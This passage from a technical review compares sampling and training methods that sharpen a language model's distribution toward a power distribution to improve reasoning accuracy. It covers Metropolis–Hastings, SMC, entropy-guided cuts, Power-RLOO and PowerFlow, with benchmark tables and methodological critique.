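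The sampler was 7 to 40 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings for Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the benchmark, and about 5 to 40 times faster across all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It took 0.8 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Metropolis–Hastings took 10 to 43 times as long. It also used a modest amount of extra memory, 2.9 gigabytes for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, because copied responses share stored data until they diverge.

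As with rollouts, most of the speedup comes from parallelism. The program generates 64 tokens for every token it keeps, more than Metropolis–Hastings does at the block size Karan and Du used.

The SMC sampler was less accurate than Metropolis–Hastings in three of the 16 settings, all on GPQA, by at most 1.1 points, or about two questions. A better test of the weighting is to compare the SMC sampler with keeping the most probable of 64 complete responses. The SMC sampler was more accurate in all six of these comparisons, by 1.0 to 12.2 points.

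### Revising where the model is uncertain

The Metropolis–Hastings sampler chooses its cut points uniformly at random, so most cuts fall after the important decisions. If a 600-token solution commits to a method at token 10, only one cut in 60 comes early enough to change it. Ten random cuts have about a 15% chance of including at least one that early.

Zhou and colleagues therefore favour cuts where the model's uncertainty has just risen. Let $h_t$ be the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution at position t. The probability of a cut there is proportional to

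$$\max\{0,\; h_t - h_{t-1}\}^{4}.$$

They use the rise in entropy because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. Calculating it requires no extra model calls, since the model already computes the next-token distributions to score the text.

To check whether such rises mark real decisions, they cut solutions to MATH-500 problems at positions with very large or very small rises and regenerated the rest 16 times from each cut. The number of distinct final answers was 63% of the number of attempts after large rises and 47% after small ones. The signal is useful but fairly weak, because cuts at small rises also often led to different answers.

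Choosing cut points unevenly requires a correction to the acceptance rule to keep the power distribution as the target. Suppose a cut point has a 20% chance of selection in the current text but only 5% in the proposed one. The reverse change is then a quarter as likely to be proposed, so the program divides the acceptance ratio by four. The chain must also be able to revise every choice, so there must be a possible cut at or before each one.

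Zhou and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, the number of steps needed grows with the number of decisions in a solution. With uniform cuts, this number grows at least in proportion to the total length divided by the position of the first decision. The proof assumes that all solutions are about equally likely and that entropy rises only at decisions, neither of which is exactly true of real text.

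Comparing these samplers is difficult because many papers reuse published scores. The MATH-500 scores that *Power-SMC* lists for Metropolis–Hastings, for example, match those of Karan and Du on all three models they share. Zhou and colleagues instead ran every sampler themselves, using their own versions of the rollout and SMC methods. They averaged eight runs, or 64 for AIME 2026. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as percentages:

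| Sampler | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 68.3 | 55.8 | 33.1 | 6.4 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, uniform cuts | 73.1 | 59.8 | 32.4 | 9.5 |
| Rollout estimation | 78.2 | 51.2 | 32.5 | 10.6 |
| SMC | 78.9 | 55.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, entropy cuts | 79.0 | 59.9 | 34.1 | 13.1 |

The parallel samplers beat uniform cuts by 5 to 6 points on MATH-500 but did worse on HumanEval, where both scored below low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, only the sampler with entropy cuts beat low-temperature sampling. Entropy cuts also had a smaller advantage over uniform cuts for other models. On MATH-500, the advantage was 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B but less than one point for Qwen3-8B-Base and both Phi models.

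Guo and colleagues use entropy mainly to save computation. Their sampler, Entropy-Guided Power Sampling, skips revisions for any block in which the entropy never exceeds a threshold. On HumanEval, 56.7% of blocks had low entropy throughout. In the remaining blocks, the sampler tends to cut the text shortly before uncertain tokens, so the model can reach them through slightly different wording.

At each cut, the model writes five new endings in parallel. Each ending j gets a weight $w_j$, equal to the Metropolis–Hastings ratio between it and the current text. The program picks one ending in proportion to these weights and accepts it with probability

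$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{W}{W - w_j + 1}\right\},$$

where W is the sum of the five weights. If the weights are 0.2, 0.5, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.5, then W is 3. The program picks the third ending half the time and always accepts it. If it picks the second, it accepts with probability 3/3.5, or 86%. With only one proposal, it would accept that ending 50% of the time.

This sampler would not reach the exact power distribution even with unlimited compute, because it skips some blocks and omits the correction for uneven cut points that Zhou and colleagues include. Guo and colleagues found that restoring the correction changed the logarithm of the acceptance probability by less than 0.1 in more than 92% of steps with five proposals. When revisions stayed within the current block, they also found no detectable difference in average log-probability between this sampler's finished responses and those from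 Metropolis–Hastings. Similarity on this one measure doesn't show that either sampler reached the target distribution.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B ran 3.5 to 12.6 times faster than with Metropolis–Hastings in the same software when revisions were limited to the current block, and 1.1 to 9.5 times faster when earlier blocks could also be revised. The accuracy gains are less certain than the speed-up, because the main results report the best of four entropy thresholds for each benchmark, from a single run. Over eight runs, the improvement on MATH-500 was statistically significant at thresholds up to 0.4, while accuracy on HumanEval and GPQA was similar to that of Metropolis–Hastings.

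### Adding a signal from inside the network

Uncertainty can also change the target distribution itself. Researchers can convert the output of a language model's intermediate layer into a provisional next-token distribution. In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) measured how deep in the network these distributions become confident. They noticed that this happened later in models trained with reinforcement learning than in their base models, so they tested whether late confidence also identifies better responses from a single base model.

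For each token, the program finds the first of seven sampled layers where the entropy is at most 0.25 nats. It divides that layer's number by the total number of layers and averages the result over the response to get a score D(y), which lies between 0 and 1. The new target is

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta D(y)},$$

with α = 4 and β = 5. This is a tilted power distribution with a reward computed from the network's internal state. The extra factor can change the odds between two responses by at most e⁵, or about 148. A difference of 1.25 nats in log-probability has the same effect at α = 4, so D(y) mostly decides between responses whose log-probabilities are nearly equal.

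On its own, D(y) is a weak guide to correctness. A randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time. Still, using D(y) inside the Metropolis–Hastings sampler improved the reported accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median gain of about 4 points, though it made the sampler 8.8% slower.

On the three benchmarks used in both papers, all nine GRPO scores and all nine Metropolis–Hastings scores reported by Meng and colleagues exactly match those in Ji and colleagues' earlier paper. Independent runs would almost never agree this closely, yet Meng and colleagues say that they trained their own GRPO models and tested every sampler in the same way. If the scores came from the earlier paper, some of the reported gain may come from differences in the test setup.

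### Earlier methods for external rewards

All these samplers build on methods for tilted distributions with any reward r. The exact next-token rule for such a distribution is

$$p^*_\beta(v \mid y_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(v \mid y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{<t}, v\big],$$

where the average runs over the base model's continuations after v. If the reward factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is $p(y)^{\alpha-1}$, this becomes the rule for the power distribution. The average then plays the same role as the lookahead factor.

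In the earlier 2 + 2 problem, a plan has probability 0.4 and is correct 95% of the time, while a guess is correct 55% of the time. If the reward multiplies the weight of every correct response by ten, the average factor is 9.55 after a plan and 5.95 after a guess, so the tilted distribution starts with a plan 52% of the time. Unlike under the power distribution, this percentage doesn't depend on how many wordings the plan has.

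The SMC power sampler can reweight partial responses early because log-probability accumulates with every token. An answer checker gives no information until the response is complete, so with a final-answer reward and ordinary sampling, all partial responses would keep equal weights until the end.

Twisted SMC, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, solves this by training a function to predict the average reward factor from a partial response. This function, written ψ, is called the twist. Each new token multiplies the weight by

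$$\omega_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\,\psi_t(y_{\le t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\,\psi_{t-1}(y_{<t})}.$$

At the last step, the program uses the true reward factor instead of the prediction. The intermediate predictions then cancel out of the total weight, so a poor twist makes the sampler less efficient but does not change the distribution it approaches as the number of partial responses grows. If the twist were perfect and the program drew tokens from the exact rule, every weight would stay equal. Rollout estimation uses the same idea but estimates the twist from fresh continuations instead of training it.

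QUEST, which Faria and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a Metropolis–Hastings sampler for machine translation. It favours translations that score well on a learned quality metric. The same approach works for any tilted distribution. If the base model writes a new ending y′ from a uniformly random cut, the base probabilities cancel and the acceptance probability is

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(r(y') - r(y))/\beta}\,\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\},$$

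where |y| is the length of the response. With β = 0.1 and equal lengths, the program always accepts a better response and accepts one whose reward is 0.1 lower about 37% of the time.

Both methods depend on external quality judgments, which limit how good the samples can be, but they can favour a correct response to which the base model assigns low probability. Power sampling tends to suppress such responses. According to Guo and colleagues, the newer *Sampling for Quality* (2026) combines the two kinds of target by multiplying the power distribution by an external reward, then samples from the result with SMC. It therefore needs a reliable reward model or checker, unlike the other power samplers.

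### Compute and guarantees

The table compares the samplers at the settings their developers used. "Tokens" means the number generated for each token in the final response.

| Method | Extra compute | Result with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original Metropolis–Hastings | About 13.5 tokens for a typical MATH-500 answer and 43 at full length, mostly one after another | Power distribution |
| Rollout estimation (Ji and colleagues) | Up to 72 tokens or more, mostly in parallel; 2.5 to 3.5 times the time of ordinary sampling | Power distribution, if candidates, rollouts and rollout length all increase |
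| SMC (*Power-SMC*) | 64 tokens in parallel; 0.8 to 3.1 times the time of ordinary sampling | Power distribution, as the number of partial responses increases |
| Entropy cuts (Zhou and colleagues) | Same number of revisions as the original | Power distribution, if the cuts can revise every choice |
| Entropy-Guided Power Sampling (Guo and colleagues) | 1.1 to 12.6 times faster than the original on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Only approximately the power distribution |
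| Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling (Meng and colleagues) | 8.8% more time than the original | Power distribution tilted by the depth score |
| Twisted SMC | Many partial responses in parallel, plus training the twist | Distribution tilted by an external reward |
| QUEST | Repeated revisions, plus a quality score for each proposal | Distribution defined by the quality metric |

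## Whether the samplers reach the power distribution, and whether reaching it helps

Most of the faster samplers would reach the power distribution with unlimited compute. Talwar and colleagues examined Metropolis–Hastings, rollout estimation and SMC with realistic amounts of compute, and concluded that all three end up searching for likely text in a way that hardly depends on α. They then trained models directly towards the power distribution to test whether a closer match gives better answers.

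### How long responses defeat the samplers

All three samplers compare log-probabilities summed over many tokens. A difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens, which is a probability ratio of about 22,000 before the sampler applies the exponent.

Talwar and colleagues compared 400 steps of Metropolis–Hastings with a greedy search that omits the acceptance rule's correction for how often the sampler proposes each text. As α grew, the ratio of the texts' probabilities, raised to the power α, dominated the acceptance rule, and the sampler behaved increasingly like the greedy search. At high α, the chains found a likely response and then barely moved.

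Suppose the program proposes text at a temperature of 1, and the new text is 10 nats less probable than the old. The acceptance probability is $e^{-10(\alpha-1)}$, which is under 1% at α = 1.5 and about 10⁻¹³ at α = 4. The program almost always rejects the new text in both cases, so the exponent makes little difference.

Karan and Du's sampler proposes text at a temperature of 1/α, so its acceptance rule compares total entropies instead of likelihoods. This comparison can be just as one-sided, because an ending with 10 nats more total entropy than the current one has the same tiny chance of acceptance.

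A chain that stops moving may have converged, because a converged chain also rejects almost every proposal when the power distribution puts nearly all its weight on one response. Wide disagreement between samplers with the same target, such as that between rollout estimation and Metropolis–Hastings on HumanEval, is better evidence of failure.

Talwar and colleagues argue that the log-probabilities of the rollouts in rollout estimation can differ by hundreds of nats. The program then picks the block with the most probable rollout, whatever the value of α. Differences that large seem unlikely for the 192-token rollouts Ji and colleagues used, but a difference of 10 nats would have the same effect.

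In SMC, each partial response's log-weight is a sum with one term per token, so the weights become more unequal as the text grows. With 64 partial responses and α = 4, Talwar and colleagues saw the effective sample size fall from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. Each resampling then copied a few prefixes many times, and the final 64 responses shared only 6 distinct prefixes.

Small differences are enough to cause this. If the log-weights are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.4 nats reduces the effective sample size from 64 to about 8. At α = 4, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a nat in total entropy over the 64 tokens.

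*Power-SMC* reports a milder decline with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 64 tokens, the effective sample size was 27.5 with a gradual increase in the exponent and 14.5 without it. Talwar and colleagues' figure is lower than both, so their run may not show the sampler at its best.

They also plotted the likelihoods of SMC responses to one MATH-500 question at α = 1.5, 2 and 4. The responses fell in nearly the same narrow band each time, although the average log-probability under the power distribution should rise with α. The band's narrowness is weaker evidence than its failure to shift, because responses from one run share much of their text. In *Power-SMC*, 16 independent runs per problem included a correct answer for about 98% of MATH-500 problems, so separate runs can differ a good deal even when each population has collapsed.

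### Selecting likely text without a power distribution

If the samplers mainly search for likely text, a simpler search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested two versions of best-of-N, which draw complete responses at a temperature of 0.25 and keep the one with the highest log-probability, either total or mean. A third method generates 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them to bring the number back to 16.

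The table gives single-response accuracy in percent, with MATH-500 before the slash and GPQA after it. Power-RLOO is the method that trains a model towards the power distribution.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
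| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
| Best-of-N, mean log-probability | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | did not converge | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH-500, best-of-N with resampling achieves most of SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling: 6.9 of 7.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, all 1.5 points for the instruct model and 3.9 of 4.9 points for Phi-3.5. On GPQA, it scores below low-temperature sampling for all three models. But there is almost no SMC gain to explain on GPQA, where SMC scores between 1.4 points below and 0.7 points above low-temperature sampling.

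Selecting among complete responses works less well for the untuned Qwen model. On MATH-500, choosing the response with the highest total log-probability is slightly less accurate than low-temperature sampling, and choosing by mean log-probability recovers only about half of the SMC gain. *Power-SMC* reports a similar result for the same model and benchmark: the most probable of 64 complete responses was correct 67.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for SMC. One likely reason is that total log-probability favours short responses, while a program that prunes every 64 tokens mostly compares partial responses of the same length.

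Likelihood is therefore only part of the explanation. *When are likely answers right?* reports that best-of-N and beam search, which repeatedly keeps the most probable partial responses, often produced text that was more probable but less often correct. Rollout estimation and SMC often produced text that was both more probable and more often correct than text from low-temperature sampling. These results are good evidence that rollout estimation and SMC help, but they don't show whether either comes near the power distribution.

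### Training a model towards the power distribution

Power-RLOO avoids the samplers. For a base model p and a trained model q, it minimizes

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log q(y) - \alpha \log p(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\alpha) - \log Z_\alpha,$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is the normalizer of the power distribution $p_\alpha$. This is the earlier self-reward objective, rescaled and with its sign reversed. The program samples responses from the model in training, scores them with both models, and adjusts q to lower the average. To reduce noise, it compares the remaining loss at each token with the average for other responses at the same position.

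Tomihari and Sato also trained a model on this target, but their training data came from a power sampler. Power-RLOO needs no such data, so a sampler's errors cannot carry over into the trained model.

The program always samples from q at a temperature of 1/α, so before any updates q is identical to token-level cooling, and training has to add only the missing lookahead. This means adding $(\log \zeta)/\alpha$ to the network's raw score for each candidate token, where ζ is the lookahead factor. In the four-response example at α = 2, training has to raise the score of *a* by about 0.55 relative to *b*.

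At this starting point, the loss at each token is α − 1 times the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution. The first updates therefore favour tokens that lead to more confident continuations. Talwar and colleagues found that the cooled model started closer to the target than the base model did and that training from it was faster and smoother. The cooled model need not always start closer. In the four-response example at α = 2, the KL divergence to the power distribution is 0.14 nats from the cooled model and 0.06 from the base model.

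Researchers can track how closely the trained model matches the power distribution because the model gives an explicit probability for every response it generates, which the samplers do not. Since $Z_\alpha$ is constant at a given α, a fall of 2 nats in the loss means the model is 2 nats closer to the power distribution.

The loss cannot be used to measure how far the model is from the power distribution, because $Z_\alpha$ is unknown for a real model. This direction of the KL divergence also puts only a small penalty on missing responses. A model that left out responses holding half of the power distribution's probability, and kept the rest in proportion, would have a divergence of only 0.69 nats. The claim that Power-RLOO matches the target better than the samplers therefore rests partly on indirect evidence, such as likelihood plots for one question, in which Power-RLOO's responses became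 more probable as α rose.

### What the closer match did to accuracy

Talwar and colleagues trained each model in four stages, at α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. Each stage had 200 steps with 320 responses per step, for a total of 256,000 responses across the four stages.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Power-RLOO had the best score on both benchmarks. It beat SMC by 1.5 points on MATH-500 (about seven questions) and 5.2 points on GPQA (about ten questions). Talwar and colleagues write that best-of-N by mean log-probability beats Power-RLOO on GPQA, but in their results Power-RLOO scores higher for both models that trained successfully. The GPQA gain is the best evidence in the paper that the power distribution can be a useful target. But it comes from a single training run, and a score of 41% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

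On MATH-500, Phi-3.5 scored only 1.9 points higher than with low-temperature sampling and 3 points lower than with SMC. On GPQA, it scored the same as with low-temperature sampling. Talwar and colleagues suggest that sharpening helps only when a model already favours good answers on the task.

The untuned Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short, degenerate responses, so it has no score. Talwar and colleagues attribute the collapse to the target itself, since shorter responses tend to have higher total probability. Their explanation is plausible because, at α = 4, a single short response with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would outweigh all full-length solutions combined if each of those had a probability below 10⁻²⁸. The instruct models may have avoided this because their earlier tuning taught them how long an answer should be.

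The gap between a sampler and its target is clearest for this model. SMC raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 63.1% to 70.6%, but training it towards the distribution that SMC is meant to sample from made its answers unusable. If Talwar and colleagues are right about the cause, SMC raised accuracy because it did not converge to that distribution. Accuracy gains from an approximate sampler are therefore not evidence that the power distribution is a good target.

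The claim that sampling can match the accuracy of reinforcement learning concerns only the scores, so it does not depend on this explanation. But the claim that RLVR produces a power of the base model loses some support. If a power sampler's output does not follow the power distribution, its similar accuracy to an RLVR model is little evidence that the RLVR model follows that distribution.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, mild sharpening through training at α = 1.5 raised pass@k at large k above the original model's, while higher exponents lowered it. A small increase in α can remove many unlikely errors before the most probable response dominates. A rise in pass@k therefore does not by itself show that training did more than sharpen the model's distribution.

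SMC did poorly in the same pass@k test, but its k responses came from a single population with shared prefixes. *Power-SMC* used independent runs, so the two results do not conflict.

Talwar and colleagues tested only models with up to about 7 billion parameters, on two benchmarks, neither of which involves programming. They also cut responses off at 1,564 tokens, about half of Karan and Du's limit. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens might collapse more severely under the power distribution, or it might have learned to avoid short answers.

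### What the samplers' developers found

The groups that developed two of the samplers had studied population collapse before Talwar and colleagues' paper appeared. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main way SMC fails. Nguyen and Zimmer's co-authors include the developers of rollout estimation. Contrary to Talwar and colleagues, they conclude that a more faithful approximation can recover gains that people often attribute to further training.

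Their sampler runs up to 32 partial responses and uses two short rollouts to estimate the lookahead factor when it resamples. They compared it with the same sampler without lookahead on three models and three benchmarks. Lookahead improved accuracy in six of the nine cases, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. The largest gain was on GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 32.3% to 42.9%.

These results suggest that lookahead is useful, but they do not suggest that exact power sampling would be better. The sampler raises the estimated lookahead factor to the power 0.5 when it chooses what to keep, while the exact rule uses the full factor. Each score also comes from a single run.

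Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, revised the SMC sampler they had helped develop. They acknowledge that its weights are a poor guide to whether an unfinished response will turn out to be correct, and that resampling can delete the only correct one. Their replacement lets weights remain unequal after resampling, with the largest up to about 5.8 times the smallest, which reduces the need to delete and copy responses.

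With 32 partial responses and α = 2, the gentler method finished with more distinct responses, 15.2 instead of 13.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, its final set contained a correct answer more often. But when the program chose one response with probability proportional to its weight, as a power sampler should, accuracy rose in seven combinations, fell in six and stayed the same in two.

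Most of the improvement in final answers came from a majority vote over the distinct responses. With the vote, the new method matched or beat the original sampler in 14 of the 15 cases. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the winning answer is not a sample from the power distribution.

### Answers that many responses share

Majority voting depends on the total probability of each answer, whereas the power distribution sharpens each response separately. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) show in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that sharpening can therefore make single responses more accurate but majority votes less accurate.

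Suppose three responses, each with a probability of 10%, reach the correct answer. Another response, with a probability of 15%, reaches a wrong answer, and 550 others, each with a probability of 0.1%, all reach different wrong answers. The correct answer has a total probability of 30%, so it wins a vote over many samples. At α = 4, its share rises to 37%, but the main wrong answer rises from 15% to 63% and wins instead.

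Yang and colleagues found that sharpening at α = 4 lowered accuracy after a vote in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. They estimated the effect of the power distribution by taking a pool of ordinary responses and weighting each one by $p(y)^{\alpha-1}$. This estimate is reliable only for large pools, and the comparison used eight responses per problem. One response can easily have most of the weight in a pool that small, so some of the loss may again come from the approximation.

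The same exponent can change the model's distribution much more on one problem than on another. For α just above 1, the KL divergence from the base model is approximately $(\alpha-1)^2/2$ times the variance of log p(y). If the standard deviation of log p(y) is five times as large on one problem as on another, the same small increase in α produces a KL divergence about 25 times as large.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, propose a different target. For each answer, they add up the probabilities of all the reasoning that leads to it, then raise the total to a power. In the earlier 2 + 2 problem, the correct answer has a total probability of 71%. If all the errors give the same wrong answer, an exponent of 4 raises this to 97%, however many wordings the calculation has. The ordinary power distribution reached only 69% with ten wordings.

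They compared their method with Karan and Du's power sampler on Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B scored 80.6% with ordinary sampling, 76.2% with power sampling, about 90% with the new method and 92.0% with a majority vote over 32 responses. Power sampling also scored below ordinary sampling on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B, but it raised that model's accuracy on a stricter version of HumanEval from 84.3% to 89.0%, and the new method reached about 92%. The new method combines evidence from several lines of reasoning as it writes one program, so it doesn't need two programs to match exactly, as a simple vote does.

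## Training on a model's own likelihood compared with training on task reward

Comparing a power sampler with a GRPO model changes the objective, the computation per response and the model's parameters all at once. A more controlled experiment trains the same model several times with the same program and changes only the reward. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie did this in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, with four objectives that all have the form

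$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here q is the model in training, and p is the model it started from.

| Objective | Reward r | KL term | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Correctness of the answer | None | Any distribution over correct responses |
| Tilted distribution | Correctness of the answer | β times the divergence from $p_\alpha$ | Proportional to $p^{\alpha}e^{r/\beta}$ |
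| Likelihood maximization | log p(y) | None | The most probable response |
| Power distribution | None | The divergence from $p_\alpha$ | $p_\alpha$ |

Power-RLOO uses the last objective. The tilted objective connects it to task reward, because a large β leaves almost a pure power distribution and a small β gives correctness the most weight.

### Results on easier and harder problems

The experiments used three instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained for 500 steps on MATH problems, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 trained for 1,000 steps on another mathematics dataset, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The table gives single-response accuracy in percent, on MATH-500 for the two 3B models and on AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) for the 4B model.

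| | MATH-500, Qwen 3B | MATH-500, Llama 3B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 58.3 | 38.2 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 44.8 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 46.3 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Likelihood training, stopped early | 63.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Likelihood training, final | 19.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
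| Task-reward training, final | 66.9 | 51.5 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

On MATH-500, sharpening at sampling time did well, and for the Qwen model, beam search beat training on task reward by 2.3 points. On the competition problems, power sampling scored below ordinary sampling in all three comparisons and beam search did in two, while training on task reward added between 4.6 and 11.4 points.

The power-sampling scores call for some caution. At α = 1 the sampler should reproduce ordinary sampling exactly, but it scored 22.4%, 16.0% and 5.5% on the three competitions, about 4 to 12 points below ordinary sampling. Something other than the exponent evidently lowered its scores, and raising α to 4 recovered part of the loss. Beam search is a separate program, so its failure to improve the competition scores is better evidence that sharpening helped little there.

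Likelihood training helped on these problems when it stopped at the right time. On AIME 2024, it raised accuracy by 5.9 points, about half the gain from task reward. But choosing the best checkpoint requires measuring accuracy, which takes labels that the method was meant to do without.

### Why more training made the models worse

The Qwen 3B model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.5% at its best checkpoint to 19.6% at the end of training. It fell because maximizing likelihood favors short responses, so a model trained this way eventually learns to stop before it has solved the problem. Talwar and colleagues blamed the same advantage of short responses for the collapse of Power-RLOO.

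For the 4B model, the likelihood reward rose steadily throughout training, while validation accuracy first rose and then dropped sharply, so the drop was not due to the optimizer failing to increase the reward. Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening at sampling time works mainly because limited computation keeps it from fully optimizing its objective, which agrees with what Talwar and colleagues found for power samplers.

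To test the explanation, they repeated the training with responses of fixed length. The models kept generating after the end token, and the reward covered the whole text, so stopping early no longer raised the reward. At test time, responses still ended at the first end token. After likelihood training, the Qwen model scored 60.0% instead of 19.6%, and the Llama model scored 44.5% instead of 1.9%.

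This control also makes the comparison of the two rewards fairer, because it removes a defect unrelated to reasoning. With fixed lengths, task reward still led by about six points on MATH-500 for both models. On Minerva, it led by two points for Qwen and trailed by one for Llama. Knowing which answers are correct therefore helped, but by much less than the collapsed scores suggest.

The tilted runs indicate how much task reward it takes to prevent a collapse. With β = 0.01, a reward of 1 adds 100 nats to a correct response's log-weight. Suppose a very short wrong response is 40 nats more probable than a correct solution. At α = 2 this gap grows to 80 nats, so the reward is enough to give the correct solution the higher weight. At α = 4 the gap grows to 160 nats, and the short response keeps the higher weight despite the reward. The Qwen 3B model followed this pattern, finishing at 63.7% with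 α = 2 and 19.4% with α = 4. With β = 0.0001, the reward adds 10,000 nats, and training at α = 4 finished at 65.6%.

Training without a task reward did not collapse when the sharpening was mild. At α = 1.25, the 4B model finished training at 35.2% on AIME 2024, 28.3% on AIME 2025 and 15.3% on HMMT, all above its starting scores. At α = 2, it finished below its starting scores on all three.

### Distilling a power sampler into the model

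Two other methods reportedly train stably at α = 4. Both remove the advantage that short responses have, so neither targets the exact power distribution.

*Sharpen Without Search* introduces on-policy power distillation, which runs an SMC sampler during training and never checks whether an answer is correct. The model being trained writes 16 partial responses at a temperature of 1/4, and a frozen copy of the starting model scores each new block of 64 tokens. The scores determine which partial responses the sampler copies or drops, and how much each one counts when the model trains on its own text.

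Without a correction, the method would also reward early stopping, because an unfinished response loses weight with every uncertain token while a finished one keeps its weight. If the unfinished responses lose 0.1 nats per token, the relative weight of a response that ended 64 tokens ago has grown by a factor of about 600. The method therefore subtracts the average loss of the unfinished responses from the log weight of each finished one. In a test with identical trained and frozen models, weighting shortened the average response by 25.9 tokens without this correction and lengthened it by 0.13 tokens with it.

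A second safeguard, called the anchor, is an optional loss term that pulls each next-token distribution towards the cooled distribution of the frozen model. It seemed necessary for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose MATH-500 accuracy fell from 49.3% to 47.8% after training without it, but rose to 52.5% with it. However, the standard error of such differences is about 2.9 points, and training was short, at 300 steps of two prompts each.

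Distillation raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 200 MATH-500 problems from 50.3% to 73.3% at a temperature of 1. Cooling the original model to a temperature of 1/4 already gave 70.1%, and the distilled model reached 78.5% at that temperature, so distillation added about 8 points beyond cooling. The results for deepseek-math-7b-rl, which had already been through reinforcement learning, are stronger evidence that distillation and cooling differ. Cooling did not change its MATH-500 score, while distillation raised it from 47.1% to 51.5%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.9 to 7.9 points.

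*Sharpen Without Search* also compares distillation with GRPO in a small experiment, using 9,600 responses generated from Qwen3-8B-Base for each method. At a temperature of 1, distillation scored 78.3% on MATH-500 and GRPO scored 74.5%. On AIME 2024 and 2025 combined, distillation scored 14.2% and GRPO scored 8.8%. Each difference is only one to two standard errors.

The GRPO run is a weak baseline for reinforcement learning, since it scored below the 78.5% that the untrained model reached on MATH-500 when sampled at temperature 1/4. In 39% of GRPO's groups, all 16 responses received the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from them. Distillation could still learn from such groups because the responses differed in probability. This helps on a small budget, but when all 16 responses are wrong, distillation only favours some wrong responses over others.

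### PowerFlow and its correction for length

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, use a technique called a generative flow network. It trains a model so that the probability of each complete output is proportional to a chosen weight. Their loss for a response of |y| tokens is

$$\left(\log Z'(x) + \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}\right)^2,$$

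where the program learns Z′ for each prompt. The loss is zero when q(y) equals $p(y)^{\alpha}$ divided by Z′ once for every token. An ordinary power distribution would divide by a single constant, whatever the length.

For α above 1, log Z′ is negative, so subtracting it adds a positive amount for each token. Suppose a typical token has a log-probability of −0.2 nats. Multiplying by α = 4 gives −0.8, and subtracting log Z′ = −0.6, the value the program would start with, brings it back to −0.2, the same as in the starting model. Length alone then gives a response no advantage, and the response becomes more probable only if its tokens are more probable than is typical for the prompt.

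Among responses of equal length, this target is exactly the power distribution. When two responses differ in length, it can rank them in the opposite order from the power distribution, which happened for about 9% of pairs in a trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Chen and colleagues prove that no other distribution with the same average length is closer to the power distribution in KL divergence. They also penalize responses that do not put the final answer in the required box.

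In an ablation with the same model, training towards the plain power distribution reduced accuracy, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, to nearly zero. Adding only the format penalty gave 14.3%, adding only the length correction 33.5%, and adding both 34.3%. Maximizing the average log-probability per token, a simpler way to correct for length, worked at first but then led the model to produce repetitive, meaningless text.

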